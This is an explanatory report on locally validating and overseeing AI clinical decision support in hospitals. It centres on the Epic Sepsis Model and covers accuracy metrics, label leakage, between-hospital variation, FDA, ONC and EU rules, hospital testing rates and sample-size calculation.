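# Local validation and clinician oversight of AI clinical decision support in hospitals

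## What AI clinical decision support does and how its accuracy is measured

AI clinical decision support is software that uses a trained model to give clinicians a risk score, warning, finding or recommendation about a patient. Hospitals often buy these models ready-made from the supplier of their electronic health record (EHR, the software for patient records and orders) or from a separate vendor. The developer trained the model on data from patients at other institutions, and the accuracy figures in the product documents are for those patients. Local validation means testing the model on the patients, data and workflow of the hospital that will use it. Clinician oversight covers who sees the output, when a clinician may set it aside, and who keeps checking the model once it is in use.

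The best-documented case is predicting sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs are vague. According to Healthcare Innovation, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic Systems' EHR in 2021. The EHR includes a predictor called the Epic Sepsis Model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

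### Kinds of tool

The Epic model is a risk score, which software computes from data already in the patient's record. Other risk scores estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate on the ward or return to hospital after discharge.

AI image readers mark suspected findings, such as bleeding in the brain, on X-rays, CT scans and similar images, or move urgent scans up the radiologist's queue. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports that 1,039 of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized, or nearly 80%, are for imaging.

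The newest decision support tools are language models that answer typed questions about a patient in prose, and several are now built into the EHR. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes one at a European university hospital that 1,028 people used for 14,910 conversations over five months. In the pilot, more than 70% of the use was for summarizing records, looking up information and drafting notes, so advice on diagnosis or treatment made up less than 30%. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare gained its own link to Epic's software in September 2026.

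Tools that produce scores or read images are easier to test than tools that write advice, because an evaluator can compare a number or a mark on an image with what later happened to the patient. Written advice has no threshold, and evaluators must first decide what would count as a correct answer.

### From data entry to clinical action

Sepsis alerts use data that nurses, laboratories and physicians enter into the patient's record during routine care. The current version of the Epic sepsis model takes in age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications, procedures and earlier use of care. Version 1, released in 2018, used penalized logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. "Penalized" means that the fitting procedure keeps the weights small, which makes the formula less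 likely to reproduce chance patterns in the development data.

The score runs from 0 to 100, and the software recalculates it throughout the stay. The interval is 15 minutes in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) and 20 minutes in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Kamran and colleagues show a schematic patient whose scores are 0.3, 1.2, 2.3, 5.0, 18.1, 22.4, 45.3 and 81.0. Their hospital, Michigan Medicine, had set the model to raise an alert at a score of 6 or higher, so the fifth score would trigger one. With a threshold of 5, the bottom of the range that Epic recommended, the fourth score would have triggered the alert.

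The EHR then alerts the person or team the hospital has chosen, such as the bedside nurse, the treating physician or a rapid response team that visits deteriorating patients on any ward. The recipient opens the chart, examines the patient and judges whether an infection is plausible. If it is, the usual orders are a lactate measurement (lactate rises in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen), blood cultures to look for bacteria, antibiotics and intravenous fluids. The patient benefits only if these orders come sooner than they would have without the alert. If a busy nurse enters vital signs an hour late, the model also receives them an hour late.

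Version 1 used antibiotic orders in the patient's record as one of its predictors, so a physician who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could raise the score that was supposed to alert her to it.

### The accuracy measures in one worked example

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. Epic had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three other health systems between 2013 and 2015, so this was an external validation, meaning a test on patients from an institution that had not supplied development data. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, 843 with sepsis and 6,128 without. It did not flag the other 1,709 sepsis cases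 or the remaining 29,775 hospitalizations without sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged (score of 6 or higher) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. Both measures start from patients whose diagnosis the evaluator already knows.

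The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, matters more to a bedside clinician, who has only the alert to go on. Here it is 843 / 6,971, or 12%. Its inverse, the number needed to evaluate (NNE), is the number of alerts someone must assess to find one true case, here about 8. The result depends on how one counts alerts. According to Healthcare Innovation's account of the paper, clinicians would need to evaluate 15 patients to find one case if the system alerts only when the score first crosses the threshold, and 109 if they reassess at every high score and look for sepsis in the next four hours.

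The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are free of sepsis, was 95%. A rule that never raised an alert would have scored 93%, because 93% of all the hospitalizations were free of sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* lists the same four percentages from the published study.

These figures all apply to a single threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. Popular accounts often misreport this number. For example, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood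 Institute's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* called the model "63% effective at detecting sepsis early", but the model detected 33% of cases.

A model can rank patients well and still give misleading probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should develop the condition. Halving every prediction from a well-calibrated model would not change its AUROC, but the predicted risks would then be half the observed frequencies. The Michigan group found that version 1 was poorly calibrated. Even with a better model, users can misread the scale. Dutta and colleagues point out that a version 2 score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

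### The dispute over the 2021 result

Epic objected mainly to the threshold. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the Michigan set-up hypothetical and said the researchers had skipped the tuning that should precede real use. It argued that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, while attending physicians and nurses should get a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. Epic also pointed out that the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

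A higher threshold might well have improved the 12% PPV, but it could not have raised the sensitivity, because it would have flagged fewer patients. It also would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The hospital's operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6 from a range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

Of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics and 183 did not. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in all, or about 38 for each of the 183 patients whom an alert might have helped, assuming the clinician would have acted on it.

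In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, attributed the difference in accuracy to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh said Epic had built a model of sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". The Michigan team used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what sepsis was and when it began.

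Epic reasonably responded in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that sepsis has no single accepted definition and that the current international consensus, Sepsis-3, did not exist when it built the first model. Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. That study compared periods before and after the alerts went live, so other changes in care could account for some of the difference, and it too identified sepsis from diagnosis codes.

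A later analysis at Michigan helps show how much the timing of the scores matters. Kamran and colleagues calculated the same model's AUROC three times on 77,582 hospitalizations, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62, close to the 2021 result, when they used only the scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. It was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians were acting (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test). In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the criteria.

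Evaluators call this label leakage, meaning that the data used for the prediction already contain a trace of the answer. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, "perhaps unintentionally" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). An earlier score also uses less data, which would make any model somewhat less accurate. Still, within one hospital and with one definition of sepsis, changing only the cut-off time moved the AUROC from above the vendor's range to well below it. Timing could therefore explain much of the gap that the two sides argued about in 2021, though nobody has re-run Epic's original analysis to confirm this.

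The 2021 evaluation is out of date as an assessment of Epic's product. Epic released version 2 in 2022, which uses the Sepsis-3 definition and has performed better in outside tests. But Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

The simplest reason is prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, PPV follows it:

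PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Sepsis incidence ranged from 2.2% to 7.1% across the four US health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. With the Michigan sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives a PPV of 4% at the lowest incidence and 13% at the highest, or about 24 and 8 alerts per true case, respectively.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals, because their patients differ in more than sepsis prevalence. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a comparison of version 1 of the model across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once, probably because very sick patients have fast pulses and abnormal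 blood tests whether or not they have sepsis. Higher sepsis prevalence should raise a hospital's PPV, but poorer discrimination may cancel part of that gain.

Such differences exist even within a single hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, the share of clinical variables with a statistically significant link to sepsis ranged from 37.7% in intensive care to 95.1% in the emergency department. Significance depends partly on how many patients a service treats, so the true difference may be smaller than these percentages suggest. Lactate was the only variable consistently linked to sepsis across all nine services.

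The definition of sepsis can also change the measured accuracy. Dutta and colleagues ran one locally trained copy of version 2 on 198,494 encounters and applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients. Depending on the definition, they counted 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832 cases, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Two hospitals that report different accuracy for the same product may simply have counted different patients as septic.

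How quickly a hospital draws and runs blood also affects how many patients the model can help. Epic advises users of version 2 of its sepsis model to disregard scores from the first hour of care if no complete blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. At the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, and so had no usable score beforehand.

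Local staff also have to match each input to a field in their own record and decide what a blank field means. Dutta and colleagues treated an empty oxygen field as room air. On a ward where nurses often leave that field blank, the calculation would count some patients on oxygen as breathing room air. AI tools that read images have a similar problem with equipment, because a scanner from another manufacturer or a different exposure setting can change contrast and texture in ways the training images did not cover.

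Several of these changes may occur at once when a model is used in another country. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), researchers trained a neural network on a public set of US intensive care records and applied it, without retraining, to 40,132 admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next six hours fell from 0.84 to 0.67. The Berlin records had no microbiology data, so the researchers had to infer suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics. Some of the drop may therefore come from this change in definition rather than from differences between the patients.

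Finally, hospitals differ in how quickly their clinicians suspect sepsis. Where they suspect it early and order cultures at once, an alert tends to arrive after they have acted. The same alert could be useful in a hospital where clinicians are slower to notice. This is why version 2's median lead time over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems. An AUROC from another hospital doesn't measure how far ahead of local clinicians the alerts will arrive.

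### Ignoring good alerts and following bad ones

However accurate a score is, a clinician has to act on it, and can wrongly dismiss it or trust it too much. Jercich's report on the 2021 study mentions both alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention because alerts are too many, repeated or irrelevant, and the habit of treating the computer's assessment as infallible. At the Michigan threshold, about seven in eight alerts were false, so a nurse who learned to dismiss them would have been right most of the time but would have missed patients who did have sepsis. A clinician who trusted the system too much might have given antibiotics to a patient with a different problem, or assumed that a patient without an alert was safe, when 1,709 patients with sepsis never triggered one.

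## What regulators and vendors leave the hospital to check

A hospital that buys an AI model cannot assume that a regulator has checked its accuracy. In the United States, the FDA reviews decision support software only if it legally counts as a medical device, and that review does not check how well the software works on the buyer's own patients. A separate federal rule requires EHR suppliers to tell hospitals how they developed and tested their predictive tools, but only until December 28, 2026. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was running in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

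### Which software the FDA reviews

Congress exempted some decision support software from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The FDA issued this guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a new version on January 29. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory devices, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment.
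2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives health care professionals support or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

AI image readers fail the first condition, which is one reason imaging makes up so much of the FDA's list of authorized AI devices. Risk scores are harder to classify because the guidance, according to the National Law Review, distinguishes a single measurement from a pattern. A score that tracks repeated vital signs might therefore fail the first condition too.

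The fourth condition matters most for clinician oversight. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A physician can check an alert against the patient's condition if it shows rising lactate and falling blood pressure, but not if it shows only a score of 45.

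Even a well-explained alert may fail the independent-review condition if the clinician has no time to review it. The FDA says that software for time-critical decisions might not allow such review. But it has not defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington & Burling points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Sepsis needs treatment within hours, so the FDA could well regard a sepsis alert as a device. A vendor could argue that the physician still has time to open the chart and check the laboratory results. The hospital should ask the vendor which view it takes and why.

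The 2026 guidance also relaxed a limit that had allowed exempt software to offer only a list of treatment options. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other criteria, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. More tools that recommend one course of action, possibly including some language models, may therefore reach hospitals without FDA review.

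None of the four conditions concerns accuracy, so a tool can meet them all and still miss most of the patients it is supposed to find.

FDA authorization gives a hospital more information about a product, because the manufacturer has had to submit evidence. For most AI devices, that evidence must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. But the evidence comes from other hospitals, so the buyer cannot use it to determine how many alerts its own wards will get or how many of them will be true.

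### The disclosure rule and its repeal

Hospitals need certified EHR software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, sets the certification requirements. Its 2024 rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified software to give users facts, called source attributes, about the predictive tools they supplied. The deadline was December 31, 2024, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health information technology association.

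The 31 source attributes covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use, the uses it was unsuitable for, its known risks, the training data, the validation results, and the plans for maintenance and monitoring. Developers also had to disclose whether the tool used demographic data or social circumstances as inputs. The software had to show users a plain-language description on screen or link to one.

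HTI-1 did not set a minimum accuracy, so a developer could disclose a poor result and still comply. It also left developers to decide which of their products counted as predictive tools. ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a guide for developers, confirms that the agency does not assess those decisions.

On October 28, 2026, ONC published another rule, HTI-5, which removes these requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists three deletions: the display of source attributes, the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, and the duty to keep both up to date. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC scaled back much of its December 2025 proposal, but these deletions remained in the final rule.

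The decision support changes take effect on December 28, 2026. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office, gives that date for the whole rule except three amendments, which take effect on January 1, 2027. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had tied the decision support changes to the rule's main effective date. Until December 28, hospitals can still look up the source attributes for the predictive tools in their EHR, and they should save a copy.

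According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary from a site on AI in medicine, ONC gave three main reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the information was really for the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, who choose the tools and can later compare the vendor's promises with the results.

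The commenters had the better argument on this point, because a committee deciding whether to buy the model has reason to read about its training data, even though a nurse on a night shift does not. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings does not show how much the disclosure duty cost, because it covers all of HTI-5, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others.

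ONC's third reason does not hold for software that the FDA exempts. The nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act still applies to it, but the rule puts the duty on the hospital. Hospitals that receive federal funds must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital can hardly do this if the vendor will not disclose the inputs.

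### What to ask for by contract

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and require them again with every update. The list below combines the most useful attributes with the FDA's labeling recommendations and the problems found with Epic's sepsis model.

| Ask the vendor for | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| The FDA authorization and the use it covers, or written reasons why the software is exempt | To know whether anyone outside the company has reviewed the evidence |
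| The intended patients, users and setting, and any uses the developer advises against | To avoid using the model on wards or age groups for which it has no evidence |
| Who developed the tool and who paid for it | To spot a commercial interest in what it recommends |
| The hospitals, dates and patient characteristics in the training and test data | To judge how closely those patients resemble its own |
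| The exact definition of the condition and of its onset | To compare the vendor's accuracy figures with local ones |
| Sensitivity, PPV and calibration by site and patient group, using only scores from before clinicians acted | To see how far accuracy varies and whether the alerts come early enough to help |
| Every input, including demographic data and clinicians' orders, and how the model handles blank fields | To match inputs to the local record, detect label leakage and comply with the nondiscrimination rule |
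| Access to time-stamped scores, and permission to test the model and publish the results | To carry out local validation and a silent trial |
| Notice of each update, with new test results and the right to postpone it | To retest the model before the change affects patients |
| A monitoring plan that names who does what, and prompt notice of failures at other hospitals | To avoid each side assuming that the other is watching |
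| For a language model, the name and version of the underlying model | To know when the system it tested is no longer the one in use |

If a vendor refuses some of these requests, the hospital can partly compensate by measuring the model's sensitivity and PPV on its own records. But it cannot learn from those records which patients the developer trained the model on, how the model failed elsewhere, or what the next update will change, so these items are the most worth insisting on.

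A small hospital may have little bargaining power, especially with its EHR supplier. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of US hospitals with predictive AI used models from their EHR developer in 2024. A hospital can't realistically replace its EHR because of one sepsis model. Hospitals have a better chance of getting what they ask for if they negotiate together or through a larger health system.

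### Guidance and certification for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It wrote the guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organizations. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The two organizations ask hospitals to find out from vendors how they tested a tool, and to keep checking it after launch, with more effort for tools that pose more risk to patients.

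In June 2026, the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification in responsible AI use. HIT Consultant (2026) describes it as the first program of its kind for US healthcare organizations. The certification's standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation of safety performance, transparency, and training.

The certification covers the organization, not the products it uses. It can show that a hospital has a committee, a policy and a process for testing its models, but not that a particular sepsis model detects sepsis there. A vendor cannot cite a customer's certificate as evidence that its product works.

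### Legal duties in the European Union and England

European law relies less on the hospital's initiative. Under the EU's medical device rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale. The rules have no exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs such an assessment, so most sepsis alerts and image readers would be high-risk.

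The Act also places duties on the deployer, the organization that uses a high-risk system. Under Article 26, a hospital must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider.

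Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This goes further than the fourth American condition because it requires that clinicians have a practical way to reject the advice as well as an explanation of it. But the Act does not set a minimum accuracy for sepsis models or require hospitals to test them on past patients before launch.

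The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028 at the latest, so hospitals planning a purchase should check which date is in force.

In England, National Health Service (NHS) organizations must follow DCB0160, a clinical safety standard for deploying health software, with or without AI. The organization appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. It lists the ways the software could harm patients, rates each hazard, decides how to reduce it and explains in a written report why it considers the software safe. A companion standard, DCB0129, requires the manufacturer to do similar work on the product.

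For a sepsis model, one hazard would be that the model gives no alert for a patient with sepsis and a nurse takes this as reassurance. The team would have to estimate how often this could happen, which is difficult without local sensitivity figures. DCB0160 therefore gives hospitals a good reason to validate models locally, although it does not prescribe a method or a minimum accuracy.

### How many hospitals test their models

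The best figures on local testing come from the 2023 answers to the American Hospital Association's annual survey on information technology, which Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025). About 65% of the 2,425 hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and fewer than half had tested them for bias.

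The federal government's figures for 2024, which seem much better, include hospitals that had evaluated only a few of their models. Chang and colleagues report that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, but the share that had evaluated all or most of their models was lower.

| Evaluated on local data for | Any models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
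|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | not asked | 79% | not asked | 58% |

The 2023 figures for all or most models are close to Nong's, so the fair comparison for accuracy is 63% with 71%, not 61% with 82%. This is a real but modest improvement.

A second analysis of the 2024 survey gives a slightly less favorable result. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 65.6% of hospitals with predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy. About a third (32.6%) did not test most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor them after launch. This analysis also counted hospitals whose models ran outside the EHR, which may explain the lower percentage.

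Independent hospitals test their models least. In 2024, 41% of them had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in larger systems. The gap had grown since 2023, when the figures were 44% and 66%. In 2024, the share was 60% for rural hospitals, 75% for urban ones, and 59% for critical access hospitals, which are small and remote. It was 80% among customers of Epic, the market-leading EHR vendor, and 52% among customers of all other vendors. These groups overlap, so readers cannot tell from the percentages whether size, money or the choice of EHR matters most.

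*Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, a Fierce Healthcare article on Nong's study, reports that hospitals were more likely to test models if they had built models themselves or had higher profit margins. A hospital that can build a model already employs people who can evaluate one, so the hospitals that depend most on a vendor's figures are often the least able to check them.

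It is also unclear what hospitals mean when they report an evaluation. The survey asked what share of their models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". A system with ten hospitals could test a model at its main teaching hospital and truthfully report it as evaluated for all ten, even though accuracy can differ greatly between them. The question covered billing and scheduling models as well as clinical ones. It did not ask how many patients the test included, whether the hospital or the vendor ran it, whether it was done before launch, or whether anyone changed the threshold or rejected a model as a result.

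The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. Yet 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had evaluated them for bias. Only 51% of hospitals responded. The analysts adjusted for size, ownership and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for the possibility that hospitals with weak oversight of AI were less willing to answer questions about it.

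These evaluation figures cover only predictive models. No comparable national figures exist for language models, although hospitals have adopted them much faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, mostly to draft notes from recorded conversations, while 69% used predictive AI. In total, 54% used AI of either kind for clinical decision support. Some early adopters had little experience of testing. Among hospitals in the 2024 survey that did none of the three kinds of evaluation for most of their predictive models, 28% were already using generative AI in their EHR.

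## Testing the model on the hospital's own patients

Local validation usually starts with a retrospective test. Analysts use past patients' records to identify who developed the condition, then compare these outcomes with the scores the model gave the patients or would have given them. The test does not affect anyone's care, and a year of records can supply thousands of patients. The team should write down its choice of patients, outcome and cut-off times before it sees any results. Each choice can change the measured accuracy considerably, and a team that chooses afterwards may pick the options that make the product look best.

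### Choosing the patients

The test patients should resemble the patients the hospital will use the model for. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, advise testers to match the entry criteria, measurement methods and moment of prediction to the planned use. For example, if surgeons will consult a model before an operation, the test must leave out measurements taken during or after the operation.

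The mix of patients can affect test results as much as the model does. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, between March and August 2024. Of the 198,494 encounters, 68% were emergency department visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. Many of these patients were easy for the model to rank below patients with sepsis. With the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that mainly wants alerts for admitted patients.

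### Defining the outcome and its time of onset

The team then needs a rule that a computer can apply to every record to decide who had the condition and when it began. Billing codes are easy to extract, but they do not give a reliable time of onset. For sepsis, three definitions based on clinical data are in common use. Dutta and colleagues applied all three to the same patients and the same scores:

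| Definition | Main use | What marks the onset | AUROC | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SEP-1 | Medicare quality reporting | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | A culture or antibiotics | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

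The PPV and warning time are for an alert threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts were most often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because more than twice as many cases met that definition. Sepsis-3 was also the definition the team had used to train the model. A hospital should choose the definition that best matches the patients it would want alerts for, and report the results for at least one other.

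Every computable definition of an illness misclassifies some patients. Wong and colleagues point out that Sepsis-3 requires cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated counts as free of sepsis. If the model flagged that patient, the test would count the flag as a false alarm. Clinicians can look for such errors by reading a sample of charts. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 records to check their data queries and definitions, which is enough to find an error that affects many records. But a random sample of 35 has about a one-in-six chance of missing an error that affects 5% of records.

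The team must also decide how soon after an alert the condition has to begin for the alert to count as correct. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested version 1 on 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston. When they required sepsis to begin within six hours of the alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. When they accepted sepsis at any time during the stay, sensitivity rose to 41.5% and PPV to 31.4%. About half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, so the higher figures include many alerts that were too late to warn anyone.

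Even the lower sensitivity is somewhat too high. The six-hour calculation counted 1,703 patients with sepsis, whose alerts had come at other times, as not having it. With those patients in the sepsis group, the sensitivity would have been 10%.

### Matching the model's inputs to local data

When local staff match the model's inputs to fields in their own records, a mistake may not cause an error message. The model may still produce a score if it receives temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, or if its lactate input is matched to a code the laboratory no longer uses.

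Analysts can find many of these faults by comparing each input's range of values and share of blanks with the vendor's figures, and then between wards. If a ward appears to have no respiratory rates, it probably records them in another field. Riley and colleagues also recommend plotting the distribution of the predictions separately for patients with and without the outcome.

If the developer has specified how the model should handle blank fields, the hospital should test that method, because it is the one that will run in practice. Otherwise, Riley and colleagues suggest trying several plausible methods.

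Timestamps cause subtler errors. A blood test has a collection time and a later time when the result reached the record. If analysts use the collection time to recalculate old scores, the model receives results earlier than it would have during the patient's stay, and its warnings appear to come sooner. Using scores that the software stored during the stay, if they exist, avoids this problem.

### How many patients the test needs

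A common rule of thumb is to test a model on at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) show how unreliable small tests can be. They simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the tests, by chance alone.

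This method bases the sample size on the precision the hospital needs. The team chooses the widest confidence interval it would accept for each measure of accuracy. It then estimates the prevalence and the model's likely performance from earlier studies, calculates the number of patients required for each measure, and uses the largest number.

Riley and colleagues calculate how many patients are needed to validate a model that predicts deterioration in patients with COVID-19, 43% of whom deteriorated. Estimating the AUROC required 347 patients. Estimating the observed/expected ratio, which is the number of patients who deteriorated divided by the number the model predicted, required 423. The calibration slope is 1 when the spread of the predictions is right, and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. Estimating it required 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated.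 This was the largest of the three numbers, so the study needed at least 949 patients.

Most conditions that hospitals want to predict are much rarer, which raises the total. For the observed/expected ratio, the calculation is:

number of patients = (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × SE²)

SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. An SE of 0.051 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.90 to 1.11 for a model whose true ratio is 1. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of risk prediction in ovarian cancer surgery, calculated that reaching this SE would require 1,538 patients if the outcome's prevalence is 20% and 18,839 if it is 2%. Both totals include between 300 and 380 patients with the outcome, but the hospital has to go through many more records to find them when the outcome is rare.

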